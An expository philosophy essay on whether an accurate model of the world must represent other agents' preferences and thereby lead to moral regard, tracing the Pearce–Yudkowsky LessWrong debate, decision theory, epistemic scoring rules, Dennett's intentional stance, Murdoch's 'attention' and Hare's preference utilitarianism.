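# Whether accurate world-modelling requires representing other agents' preferences

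## The question and the three claims inside it

An agent that lives among other agents has to predict them, and people usually predict each other by working out what the other person wants. Some philosophers think that someone who ignores what others want has made a mistake about the world, and would come to care about others if she saw them accurately. Other philosophers think a person can know what others want without caring about them, as a good con artist does. The dispute draws on ethics, philosophy of mind and decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and goals.

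A long exchange on the subject began in 2013 with a hamburger. The users lukeprog and crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide they posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, illustrated some rules of choice with a diner, Jane. She is at a new restaurant. Any chef can make an edible hamburger, monkfish is superb or terrible depending on the cook, and Jane cannot put a probability on the cook being good. Her options look like this:

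| What Jane orders | If the cook is skilled | If the cook is not |
|---|---|---|
| The hamburger | an acceptable meal | an acceptable meal |
| The monkfish | a superb meal | an awful meal |
| Nothing | she stays hungry | she stays hungry |

The hamburger is better than going hungry whichever chef is in the kitchen, so the dominance principle favours it over no main course. It also has the best worst case, so the cautious maximin rule favours it over the monkfish. The authors took the example from a 2009 textbook by Peterson and used it to explain these rules. The table does not include the outcome for the cow.

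David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for an end to suffering in humans and other animals, objected in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ*. He wrote that Jane was irrational because she had discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed, and he meant this as a criticism of her intellect as well as her morals. He thought a rational agent would overcome the bias towards herself and weigh every first-person perspective impartially, so she would not let a weak preference beat a strong one merely because the weak one was her own. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his LessWrong comments, Pearce explains that the use of Jane as a paradigm of rationality had annoyed him. "Paradigm" is a stretch for a diner in a worked example, but his objection had some basis, because the *Decision Theory FAQ* had defined its subject as what a perfectly rational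 agent would choose.

The first commenter to reply said that "rationality" on LessWrong meant getting what you want or believing true things, and that neither tells you what to want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the artificial intelligence theorist who founded the site, added that a mind could know what others want well enough to predict and manipulate them, and still not care. His usual example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make more paperclips. He suspected that the whole disagreement came from moral realism, roughly the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, but Pearce denied that he needed that view.

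### What the words mean

Yudkowsky and Pearce often talked past each other, partly because they used the same words differently. A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict what will happen, including how the world will respond to its own actions. Jane's model includes her beliefs about chefs. This definition is closer to Yudkowsky's usage than to Pearce's, since Pearce wanted "understanding" to cover more than modelling and prediction. He held that to understand a bat, one must know what echolocation is like for the bat.

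A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes. Representing a preference means having information about what another agent wants, which is different from predicting what it will do. A farmhand who knows only that cattle turn back at a loud noise can predict the herd's behavior fairly well without any view about what cattle want.

Moral regard means giving weight to another agent's preferences or welfare in one's choices, for that agent's sake. A slaughterman who keeps his cattle calm only because frightened animals give worse meat takes their fear into account but has no moral regard for them.

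Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs well, with truth as the aim. Instrumental rationality is choosing well by the standard of one's own goals. Yudkowsky described the two as a division of labour, and the standard formula of decision theory makes the division visible. The agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*. P(*s*) is the probability that the agent gives to each state, and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility, a number that is higher the more the agent likes what *a* leads to in that state. Epistemic rationality governs P, and the agent's wants determine u. In Yudkowsky's view, the cow's preference can be one of the facts that P covers, in any amount of detail, while u counts only burgers. Pearce wrote that the dispute was over which preferences to include in a utility function, that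 is, in u. His distinctive claim was that a mind that got the facts completely right would have to include the cow's preference in u.

### Two views of preference, and a third thing

What Jane fails to take into account, if she fails, depends on what a preference is. Economists and philosophers have two accounts, which Dietrich and List (2016) illustrate in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Franz leaves his office to get a cappuccino at Starbucks, and an economist explains this by saying that he has a preference for coffee and believes Starbucks has some and the office does not. A behaviourist thinks this explanation only redescribes the pattern in Franz's behaviour, while a mentalist thinks it picks out something real in Franz that, like an electron, nobody observes directly. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. They argue that a theory based on evidence from choices can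 be about more than choices, just as archaeologists who dig up pots are studying more than pots.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the dispute over what preferences are from a time when economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure, so preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should settle for rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether, but most economists did not go that far.

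The choice-based view is attractive because it is precise. *What Are Preferences?*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, presents the idea that one can derive an agent's probabilities and preferences together from patterns in its behaviour. These patterns must satisfy certain axioms. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, and its rankings must not be circular. If it ranks one outcome above another, mixing the same third outcome into both must not reverse the ranking. And for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best, there must be some gamble between the worst and the best that the agent finds as good as getting the middle one for certain.

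The last condition yields numerical utilities. Suppose hunger has a utility of 0 and good monkfish has a utility of 1. If Jane is indifferent between a certain hamburger and a gamble with a 40% chance of hunger and a 60% chance of good monkfish, her utility for the hamburger is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

However, the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying all of Jane's utilities by a thousand would not change her choices, and the same holds for the cow. The cow's choices could show that she would accept almost any gamble to escape the knife, but choices alone cannot show that her preference is stronger than Jane's, because they don't put the two preferences on one scale. Pearce's objection depends on that comparison, so he needs more than the bare choice-based view.

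A second difficulty with inferring preferences from choices is that people prefer many things they will never get to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the examples of a candidate winning the presidency and of no hurricane striking Puerto Rico. The problem is worse for the cow, since no one offers her a choice between the field and the slaughterhouse. A behaviourist can appeal to what she would choose if someone did, but the evidence is then rather weak.

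The mentalist can at least treat strength as a feature of the mental state behind the choice, but this may not capture what troubled Pearce. A preference ranks one thing against another, while pain does not seem to need a comparison. A calf may have no notion of death, and so no ranking of life above it, but the blade will still hurt her. Avoiding pain is a felt interest, an interest in how one's own experience goes, and it may be more than a pattern in choices or a mental ranking. The *Decision Theory FAQ* draws a related distinction, warning readers not to confuse happiness with the utility that describes an agent's decisions. Pearce held that agony is a felt state separable from any signalling job it does, yet he switched freely between the cow's "preference" and her "perspective". The two differ, because someone might have the cow's ranking exactly right and still lack phenomenal knowledge,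 which is knowledge of what her experience is like for her.

### From accuracy to regard

The view that accurate sight leads to care contains three claims, and it helps to give them names:

- The representation claim: an accurate world model must represent others' preferences.
- The sharing claim: one cannot fully represent a preference or a feeling without having a counterpart of it.
- The weighing claim: a rational agent must give weight to the preferences it accurately represents.

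If all three claims hold, Jane's accurate model of the world represents the cow's preference not to die. Because it represents that preference fully, Jane has something like it herself, some motivation of her own against the killing. Because she is rational, she gives it weight, so she considers the cow's life as well as the menu price when deciding whether to buy the burger. She might still order it. Pearce wanted *impartial* weight, which is a much stronger requirement than the weighing claim. Jane would satisfy the claim even if she counted the cow's preference at a tenth of her own.

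If the representation claim is false, Jane's model can be accurate without representing what cows want. With such a model, she has no cow preferences to share or weigh.

If the sharing claim is false, Jane can know the cow's preference as she knows its weight in kilograms, without being moved by it. A defender might try to do without the sharing claim by insisting that a rational agent must give weight even to a preference that does not move her. That may be right, but Jane's caring would then depend on a separate requirement about what she should want, not on accuracy. The first commenter's point was that rationality imposes no such requirement.

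If the weighing claim is false, Jane can feel the pull and override it entirely, or get rid of it by not thinking about slaughterhouses at lunch, without any failure of reason.

Killing the cow for a burger could be wrong on ordinary moral grounds whether or not the three claims are true. If they are false, the only argument that fails is that Jane, reasoning well, would have spared the cow if she had seen it clearly.

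### Three ways to ignore a cow

"Ignoring" what someone wants covers three quite different conditions, and the exchange of 2013 ran them together.

Jane may have no belief about the cow's preference, because she thinks about chefs and fish and the question never comes up. She may instead have a false belief, such as that cattle feel nothing or that they mind slaughter only slightly. Pearce stressed that representation comes in degrees, so underrating the cow's terror is enough to make her belief false. Or she may know what the cow wants, and how badly, and give it no weight.

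Everyone, including Yudkowsky, agrees that a false belief is an epistemic failure. It is less clear whether having no belief is one. Pearce and Yudkowsky's actual disagreement was about someone who knows of another's preference but gives it no weight, and Pearce gave two different answers about this case. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* he imagines Jane and a second woman, Jill, in a slave-owning society. Both know that their slaves' wish to be free is stronger than their own wish for a comfortable life. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane acts on her own preference because it is the one she can feel. Pearce calls Jane irrational even though, by his own description, she has the relative strengths right, so his judgment relies on the weighing claim and not on the sharing claim.

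Elsewhere Pearce denied that anyone could fully know a preference without giving it weight. A commenter, Kyre, proposed a being named Cow Satan, who has studied slaughter for centuries, has virtually lived through it, and gives the cow's preference zero weight. Pearce replied that Cow Satan was, as far as he could tell, impossible. On this answer, which depends on the sharing claim, anyone who seems to know the cow's preference and not care has misrepresented the cow. A reader can accept either of Pearce's answers without the other, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

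Philosophical arguments, mathematical theorems and experiments help with different parts of the question. An argument can show that a claim follows from what knowledge, pain or rationality *is*, or refute it with one coherent counterexample. The sharing and weighing claims depend mostly on such arguments. Theorems are better suited to the representation claim. Under stated assumptions, a mathematician can prove that a good enough predictor must carry certain information, or that behaviour does or does not determine the preferences behind it. But a theorem that takes an agent's utility function as an input cannot establish what that function ought to contain. Experimenters can compare predictors that represent preferences with predictors that use only behaviour rules (learned links from situations to actions that do not mention wants). They can also measure whether people or machines that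 read others accurately treat them better. Even a strong correlation, however, would not show that any of the three claims is necessarily true. A single accurate but indifferent mind would count heavily against the idea that accuracy guarantees concern, although a defender of the sharing claim could always reply that the mind was not accurate enough.

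## Whether leaving preferences out is an error or only a gap

Jane, the diner, ordered her hamburger without thinking about the cow. She has no false belief about what cattle want, because she has no belief on the subject. If the representation claim is true, her picture of the world is still defective. Defenders of the claim have to explain what the defect is, since her picture also leaves out the number of sesame seeds on the bun and nobody faults her for that.

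### Believing only truths, and believing all of them

Someone who wants the truth aims both to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. A person who cared only about avoiding error could succeed perfectly by believing nothing. As Brian Talbot points out in *Repugnant Accuracy*, philosophers have known since William James that avoiding error can't be the only aim. Many of them accept veritism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines as the view that only true belief has final epistemic value and only false belief has final disvalue. A veritist can hold that Jane has missed something good by knowing nothing about the cow. But most people never learn the capital of Burkina Faso, and they break no rule by not knowing it.

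To show that Jane made an error, a critic needs a rule that she broke. The obvious candidate is the truth norm, that you ought to believe all and only truths. *Against the Truth Norm*, a draft paper, states this norm in order to refute it. Jane follows the "only" part. The "all" part requires her to have a belief about the cow, but also one about the sesame seeds.

Gilbert Harman thought in *Change in View* (1986) that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. Anyone who believes that it is raining can infer that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and can go on adding alternatives forever. These beliefs would all be true, but storing them would waste a limited brain. Jane Friedman, who calls such beliefs junk, drew a more radical conclusion from Harman's principle. As Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2022) explain her argument, a person's evidence may require or permit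 a belief that she still should not hold, because it would be clutter. What counts as clutter depends on her interests. So someone with no interest in cattle not only may ignore what they want but ought to, which is an uncomfortable result when the topic is whether something suffers.

However, the clutter argument is about limited storage, and Jennifer Carr (2015) points out in *Epistemic Expansions* that clutter is no problem for an ideally rational agent. Pearce was talking about an ideal agent, which has room for both the cow and the sesame seeds. Harman's principle therefore excuses Jane but not Pearce's agent.

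*Against the Truth Norm* offers an argument that covers ideal minds too. Suppose the following are both true:

- The cow fears the knife.
- Jane does not believe that the cow fears the knife.

Suppose the cow is afraid and Jane doesn't believe it. If she ought to believe every truth about the world as it is, she ought to believe both that the cow is afraid and that she doesn't believe it is. But once she believes the cow is afraid, the second belief is false, so a norm against false belief has required her to have one. The philosopher Roy Sorensen called truths of this kind, which combine a fact with someone's failure to believe it, blindspots.

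A defender could read the norm another way, so that Jane ought to believe whatever she would believe in any world where she knew everything. There are countless such worlds, though, and some have no cows in them. This version therefore does not even require her to believe that cows exist. (The draft makes the point with cats.)

A duty to have true beliefs about what others want would be enough for Pearce, and it mostly escapes the paradox facing a duty to believe every truth. But he would need a reason to single out preferences over facts about sesame seeds. The natural reason is that what the cow wants matters more. That is plausible, but it sounds like a moral reason, and Pearce was trying to get from accuracy to moral regard without assuming moral regard.

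### When a gap becomes a failure

Some gaps are errors even without a moral premise. If Jane wants to know whether her neighbour will complain if she keeps hens, but never considers whether he likes a quiet morning, she has done badly by the standard of her own inquiry. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) remarks that he does not usually learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, although he easily could if it interested him. That ignorance would be a fault if someone had asked him for the ratio and he had not bothered to look. How often an agent's own questions will lead it to consider what other agents want depends partly on what a good predictor must contain, which is a question for theorems.

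It also matters whether the evidence is in plain view. Dennett notes that people are very sceptical of "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who watched it being loaded. A slaughterhouse worker who hears cattle bellow every morning, and has no opinion on whether they mind, is in a similar position. Philosophers disagree about whether he has broken an epistemic rule, because they disagree about whether there are positive epistemic duties, which are duties to form beliefs and not merely to avoid bad ones. *Against the Truth Norm* cites Chase Wrenn and Mark Nelson as sceptics about such duties, and Jonathan Ichikawa and Mona Simion as opponents of that scepticism. If there are such duties, the worker has probably failed in one, but Jane, in a restaurant a long way from any cattle, probably hasn't.

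A gap may also come with a false belief. If Jane goes through her table of burger, monkfish and nothing, and concludes that she has considered everyone with something at stake, she is wrong. Perhaps most people who leave someone out tacitly believe something like this, but they don't have to, since Jane could accurately believe that she has considered only her dinner.

Losing a belief is worse than never having had it. Carr argues that it is at least sometimes irrational to drop an opinion when one's evidence has not changed. Suppose Jane visited a farm as a child and came away fairly sure that cattle dread the truck. If she later stops having any view on this so that she can enjoy her lunch, she has dropped a belief that her evidence still supports. Real people who eat meat may go further than having no view. There is evidence that people deny minds to the animals they eat, and anyone who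 wrongly does that has a false belief and not just a gap.

### Keeping score

Some philosophers have tried to measure how good a set of beliefs is, and their efforts show how hard it is to assign a penalty to a gap. They usually work with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The Brier penalty for a credence *c* is (1 − *c*)² if the claim is true and *c*² if it is false, so certainty in a truth gets no penalty and a confident mistake gets a large one.

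Agent B has a credence of 0.9 in each of two physical truths and no opinions about anything else. Agent A has the same two credences, and also has a credence of 0.7 in each of three truths about what her neighbour wants. The penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 for each physical belief and 0.3² = 0.09 for each belief about the neighbour. A's total penalty is therefore 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, far worse than B's 0.02, even though A knows everything B knows and more.

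One remedy is to score each belief as 0.25 minus its penalty. A noncommittal credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, so a belief scores above zero only if it is more accurate than that. The physical beliefs now score 0.24 each and the beliefs about the neighbour 0.16 each.

| Method of scoring | B | A | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total penalty (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.29 | B |
| Total of 0.25 minus penalty | 0.48 | 0.96 | A |
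| Average of 0.25 minus penalty | 0.24 | 0.192 | B |

Each agent's beliefs are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how they treat questions on which an agent has no opinion, which is the subject of Carr's paper. She calls it an epistemic expansion when someone keeps her old credences and forms credences in new propositions, as B would if he started to think about the neighbour.

When we add up penalties, having no opinion adds no penalty, just like having a perfect opinion. Carr shows that a rational agent would then have credences only in tautologies, which she could be sure were true, and contradictions, which she could be sure were false.

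Averaging leads to the same place more slowly. We can see why by asking what A should expect by her own lights, given that she does not know which of her beliefs are true. The expected penalty for a credence *c* is

*c*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *c*)*c*² = *c*(1 − *c*),

which is 0.09 for her physical beliefs and 0.21 for the ones about her neighbour. Subtracting from 0.25, she expects a score of 0.16 for each physical belief and 0.04 for each of the others. Her expected average is 0.088, but it would be 0.16 if she forgot about her neighbour. An agent who wanted a high average would make herself ignorant of everyone who was hard to read.

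The total in the middle row works better. Its expected value for any one belief is 0.25 − *c*(1 − *c*) = (*c* − 0.5)², which is never negative, so A never expects to gain by dropping an opinion. Misreading the neighbour also scores worse than ignoring him. If A had a credence of 0.3 in a true claim about what he wants, she would score 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24 for it, while B scores zero for having no view.

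But the baseline of 0.25 works only for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the neighbour wants exactly one of tea, coffee and water. If having no opinion amounts to a credence of 0.5 in each, the credences add up to 1.5, which is incoherent. Carr considers replacing 0.5 with whatever credences are maximally unopinionated. That might be a third for each drink, but if we first split credence equally between hot and cold drinks, tea gets a quarter. There seems to be no neutral way to divide the possibilities, and the penalty for a gap depends on how we divide them.

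Carr also considers a more generous score, which gives credit for any distance from falsehood. If each belief scores 1 minus its penalty, A gets 4.71 and B gets 1.98. Having no opinion is then as bad as being certain of a falsehood. This score suits the representation claim best, because every gap lowers the total, but a gap about the cow lowers it no more than a gap about the sesame seeds. The score also seems to require people to invent concepts. Carr imagines calling a friend named Rachel "Srachel" on Tuesdays, to have more propositions to believe. She argues that even under this score, people aren't irrational for lacking beliefs they have no means of acquiring. Her example is Frank Jackson's Mary, who has never seen colour and so cannot conceive of what red looks like. Jane may likewise be unable to conceive of what it is like to be a cow.

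Richard Pettigrew treats all this as "the population ethics of belief". Population ethics asks, among other things, whether a huge number of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of very happy people. The view that it could is known as the repugnant conclusion, and adding up totals leads to it for beliefs as well as for people. On the middle row's method, certainty in a truth scores 0.25 and a credence of 0.51 in a truth scores 0.0099, so twenty-six of these faint inklings together outscore one certainty. Talbot asks us to compare certainty about all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire with a vast number of inklings about whether there are particles at particular points in space. With enough inklings, their total score is higher.

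Talbot reports that Pettigrew accepts this because he thinks every way of avoiding it is equally bad. Talbot agrees that the usual ways of avoiding it fail. For example, if only credences above 0.9 had positive value, adding enough credences of 0.89 in truths would be worse than adding one certainty in a falsehood. Talbot's own solution is that some topics are boring. On his view, accurate beliefs about the dust motes on his desk have no epistemic value, or so little that no number of them could outweigh a belief worth having.

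This seems right about dust motes, but it means we can't tell whether A is better off than B until we know what the neighbour wants. He may want his daughter to recover from her illness, or he may want the blue bin to the left of the green one. Talbot leaves open whether topics are interesting for purely epistemic reasons or partly for practical ones. If the daughter's recovery is interesting because it matters to the neighbour and he matters, Pearce has once again assumed what he wanted to prove.

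Even if A clearly had the better set of beliefs, that would not show that B ought to be more like her or had done anything wrong. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against deriving what we ought to believe from the value of being in some state of mind. He thinks this derivation permits implausible trade-offs, as similar derivations often do in ethics.

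### The Martians who predict everything

B's gap was small, and he made no predictions about his neighbour. Dennett considered a much more extreme case of leaving preferences out, borrowed from Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so intelligent that they can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They calculate where every particle will go, so they know days ahead what ink marks will record the closing price on Wall Street. They don't need what Dennett calls the intentional stance, the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

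Dennett thinks the Martians would still be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers on the dial and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have gone on in the same way. If the Martians do not see this, Dennett argues, they have missed a real pattern.

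He also describes a prediction contest between an Earthling and a Martian, who hear Mrs. Gardner's side of a telephone call. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a bag. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction but has to work out, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so miss another vehicle.

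Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a criterion for what the Martian missed. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has found that description. If a cow has a million chances to walk towards an electric prod or away from it, and she walks away 99% of the time, listing every choice takes a million bits. Writing "she avoids the prod" and then listing the exceptions takes about 81,000 bits, if the exceptions are scattered at random. Her avoidance is therefore a real pattern despite the exceptions, and it would be one even if no observer noticed it.

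A sceptic can reply that the Martian lacks only a shorter description. It gets every particle right. If asked what would have happened had the broker dialled with his left hand, it reruns the calculation and gets that right too, as it does for every other variation. But it can't say what all the successful orders have in common.

By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, so the sceptic has conceded that the pattern exists. But the sceptic has a good point about accuracy. A world model is meant to predict, and the Martian's model could not predict any better. Leaving out desires is therefore a gap, and it becomes an error only if the Martian wants to know something that can't be explained without them, such as why the brokers are shouting.

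Dennett comes close to allowing this. He points out that the Martian, by betting with the Earthling, already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and desires, and he thinks any creature that theorises and communicates must see itself in those terms. So the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire. But he concedes that they might never apply these concepts to us, and that a creature has to apply them to its fellows only if it has certain interests, such as learning what those fellows know.

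The Martian does represent the broker's desire in a weaker sense. If desires depend entirely on how particles are arranged, its model contains the information, much as a recording of a Hungarian speech contains the argument even for a listener who doesn't know Hungarian. The representation claim may be true of perfect predictors in this sense, but it is then too weak to give Pearce's argument much support, because nobody comes to care about a desire they haven't noticed in the positions of 10²⁷ atoms.

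Eliminativists deny that the Martian has missed any fact. Paul Churchland, the best-known defender of this view, argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires belong to a folk theory that is probably false. He complained that the theory explains very little about sleep, memory or mental illness and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. If he is right, an accurate model of the world should leave out preferences for the same reason it leaves out witches, and Jane is more accurate in saying nothing about what cows want than Pearce is in discussing it.

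Dennett can point to Mrs. Gardner's kitchen, where the folk theory worked with almost no information. Success does not prove that a theory is true, since Ptolemy's astronomers predicted the planets rather well with epicycles that don't exist. But the planets' looping paths across the sky are real whatever causes them, and Dennett only needs the patterns in people's behaviour to be real in the same way. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which some critics think are obviously useful fictions and others think are obviously real. For his purposes it may not matter which. He accepts that where the pattern breaks down, as when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes or wants, and in that case a model that doesn't specify it leaves nothing out.

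So the eliminativist probably does not defeat Dennett, but the part of Dennett's view that survives is modest. His strategy works on clams and, a little, on thermostats, which behave as though they want the room at a certain temperature. A complete account of the house might mention the thermostat's "preference" as a pattern, but nobody thinks that seeing this pattern clearly would make us care about the thermostat. The cow has a claim on Jane only if its dread is more than a shorter way of describing its behaviour.

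### Whether one has to care in order to see

Pearce thought that accuracy leads to regard. Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, thought that people often need something like love before they can see each other accurately. In *The Idea of Perfection* (1964) she describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished, undignified, too familiar and tiresomely childish, though she has excellent manners and never shows it. Murdoch lets us suppose that the couple have emigrated, or that the young woman has died, so that nothing in the mother's conduct changes. The mother then reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful instead of undignified and childish. Murdoch calls this way of looking "attention",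 a word she took from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze.

Murdoch's example shows at most that one woman saw better when she made an effort to be fair. It doesn't show that regard is strictly necessary for accuracy. If regard were necessary, anyone who saw others accurately would already care about them, and Pearce's conclusion would follow more directly.

The mother's new view of her daughter-in-law may not be more accurate than her old one. People who want to like someone often overlook that person's faults, and Murdoch was aware that the mother might be deluding herself. The change may also be only in the mother's taste, since "spontaneous" and "undignified" can describe the same behaviour. But if she used to take her daughter-in-law's familiarity for disrespect and now takes it for a wish to be close, she has changed her mind about what the young woman wants, and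 one of those readings fits the evidence better.

If the kinder reading is right, the mother may have reached it through affection, or only by trying to set her jealousy aside. A good historian, for example, can set aside a grudge against a dead politician without coming to love him.

The example of a confidence trickster suggests that setting one's illusions aside can be enough to understand someone accurately. He studies a widow closely and learns that she is lonely, that her children have stopped asking about their father, and that she hates to be a burden. He remembers the grandchildren's names. He has to avoid snobbery and wishful thinking, because he could lose the money if he is wrong about what she wants, and he uses what he has learned to take her savings. Dennett similarly illustrates how well the intentional stance works on mammals by noting that it helps people design better traps.

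A follower of Murdoch could answer that the trickster sees only what he can use. He knows the widow's weak points but not what she hopes for her garden. That may be true of a hurried trickster, but it is a gap rather than an error, and a patient trickster who marries her and waits ten years will know about the garden too. The follower might then insist that he still fails to see the widow herself, because he does not see that her wishes count. That could be so, but he already knows enough about her wishes to rob her, and learning more about them would not show him whether they count.

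## Hare's argument that knowing a preference means acquiring one

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare claimed that a person cannot fully know another's preferences without acquiring equally strong preferences about what should happen to himself in that person's place. A confidence trickster, for example, seems to know what a widow wants without wanting any of it himself. If Hare was right, either the trickster wants not to be robbed in the hypothetical case where he is the widow, or he doesn't fully know how much she wants to keep her savings.

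This is a version of the sharing claim. Hare used it to argue that anyone who knows the facts and thinks morally must be a preference utilitarian, someone who believes the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, calls it the Knowledge Requirement and points out that it was new in 1981. Hare had earlier tried to derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral words and ordinary facts about what people want. Because the Knowledge Requirement is about what knowing is, someone like Pearce could use it without first assuming anything about morality.

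### Wanting something now for a case that isn't real

A sober woman may know that after six drinks she would want to drive home. What she wants now, for that case, is that someone take away her keys. Wanting to drive is the preference she would have in the situation, and wanting someone to take her keys is the preference she has now about the situation. The two have different forms:

- If S were the case, I would prefer X.
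- I now prefer that, if S were the case, X.

Hare thought that if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this principle conditional reflection, and the wording here follows Rabinowicz's *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (2009). The woman with the car keys looks like a counterexample, but Hare had reasons for his view.

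Hare began with suffering. Someone who suffers wants it to stop, and someone who believes she would suffer in a certain situation seems to want now for it to stop if she were ever in that situation. Whether knowing what pain feels like always brings such a wish is a large, separate question. In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a defence of Hare, Elstein (2013) finds Hare's claim somewhat plausible for suffering but notes that Hare then extended it to all preferences.

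Hare based the extension on the meaning of the word "I". He thought that to call a person "I" is partly to side with that person and want his preferences satisfied, as well as to pick him out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates this with Napoleon, who very much wanted to win at Waterloo. On Hare's view, anyone who seriously supposes "if I were Napoleon" already wants, within that supposition, Napoleon to win.

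The supposition has to be thorough. A teetotaller who imagines himself at a bar with an alcoholic's friends, but keeps his own indifference to drink, learns nothing about what the alcoholic wants. He also has to imagine having the alcoholic's body, character, beliefs and desires, "not just the shoes but also what they are sitting on", as Rabinowicz puts it. Hare thought a person could even imagine being a stove or a tree, though it would be pointless, because he could not care what happened to him as a stove. A cow does care what happens to her, so if Jane fully knew the cow's preference, she would want nobody to slaughter her if she were that cow.

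Coetzee doubts that it makes sense for Jane to imagine being an animal. If nothing of her body or character remains in the imagined case, it is hard to see why the animal is Jane, and therefore why its wishes should be hers in any sense that would move her.

### Two students and a bicycle

Rabinowicz works through the argument with an example from his own teaching. He has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, at his department, without fixing a time. The secretary phones him at home to say they are already waiting. The weather is beautiful and he would much rather cycle than drive, but the students want him there as soon as possible. His preference for cycling has a strength of +4, and John's and Mary's preferences against it are −3 and −2.

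These numbers depend on putting different people's preferences on one scale, which we can't do from choices alone. Hare thought we could do it by asking what we would prefer if we were immediately put in someone else's position with that person's preferences, and then comparing preferences of our own. Rabinowicz knows that this is highly contentious but grants it for the sake of argument. A preference utilitarian can then calculate 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 and tell the teacher to take the car.

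Hare wanted to show that the teacher would reach the same answer by thinking about what he ought to do. In Hare's view, moral judgments are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely judges that he ought to cycle thereby wants to cycle. They are also universalizable, so anyone who makes a moral judgment about one situation must make the same judgment about every situation with the same general features, no matter who occupies which role. If the teacher judges that he ought to cycle, he must also prescribe cycling for the case where he is the student looking at the clock.

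This gives him three situations to think about. Once he knows that he would oppose cycling with a strength of 3 in John's place, he acquires a preference of −3 about that case by conditional reflection. When he thinks about Mary's place, he acquires a preference of −2 in the same way.

| Situation | Whose place the teacher occupies | His own present preference about cycling in that situation |
|---|---|---|
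| s1, the actual one | his own | +4 |
| s2, imagined | John's | −3 |
| s3, imagined | Mary's | −2 |

All three preferences in the right-hand column belong to the teacher. He had only one of them when the telephone rang.

Hare expected people to resolve such a set of preferences as they would any inner conflict. His own example was a motorist who wants to move someone else's bicycle so that he can park. If the bicycle were the motorist's own, he would compare the nuisance of moving it with the nuisance of having nowhere to park, and act on the stronger preference. Hare thought that full knowledge of the cyclist's preference puts the motorist in the same position, since both preferences are now his. In the same way, the teacher has preferences against cycling with a combined strength of 5 and a preference for it with a strength of 4, so he drives.

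### Wanting what a sadist wants

If the teacher had a sadistic disposition, he would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make him now want himself to cause pain in that case. Rabinowicz raises this objection himself, and Elstein adds other examples. Someone who would want heroin if she were addicted need not now want to get it in that case. Someone who would eat a lot of crisps if he thought them healthy does not now want himself to eat them in that case.

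Hare could reply that these preferences exist but are outweighed by stronger ones. Perhaps the teacher does acquire a preference that his sadistic self should have his way, but his horror at cruelty outweighs it. It is hard to know what evidence could distinguish a preference that is always outweighed from no preference at all. The reply also fits the crisps example badly, because a man who thinks about the version of himself who believes that crisps are good for him doesn't seem torn and just thinks that this other self is mistaken.

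Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality, which well-integrated and self-confident people would meet, rather than as part of what knowledge means. Bas van Fraassen proved that someone who violates a similar principle for beliefs will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, as long as she thinks the hypothetical situation has some chance of being real. Rabinowicz once hoped that such an argument might work for preferences too. But Hare needed it to cover cases like the teacher's, where the chance of actually being in exactly John's position is zero, so nobody can set up the bets.

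Elstein restricts the principle instead. In his view, we adopt a hypothetical preference only if we think it reflects the interests of the person who would have it, and otherwise we correct it. Suppose I liked strawberry ice cream better than chocolate but had mixed up the tubs. I would reach for the chocolate, but I now prefer that I get the strawberry in that case.

He also leaves out preferences that do not concern a person's own life. I can know that I would want Venice to survive if I cared very much about it, without now wanting it to survive for the sake of a version of me who may never hear what happened to it. Gibbard had reached a similar view. Hare wrote in 1976 that his theory counted what people would desire if they were fully informed and unconfused, but he left this restriction out of *Moral Thinking*.

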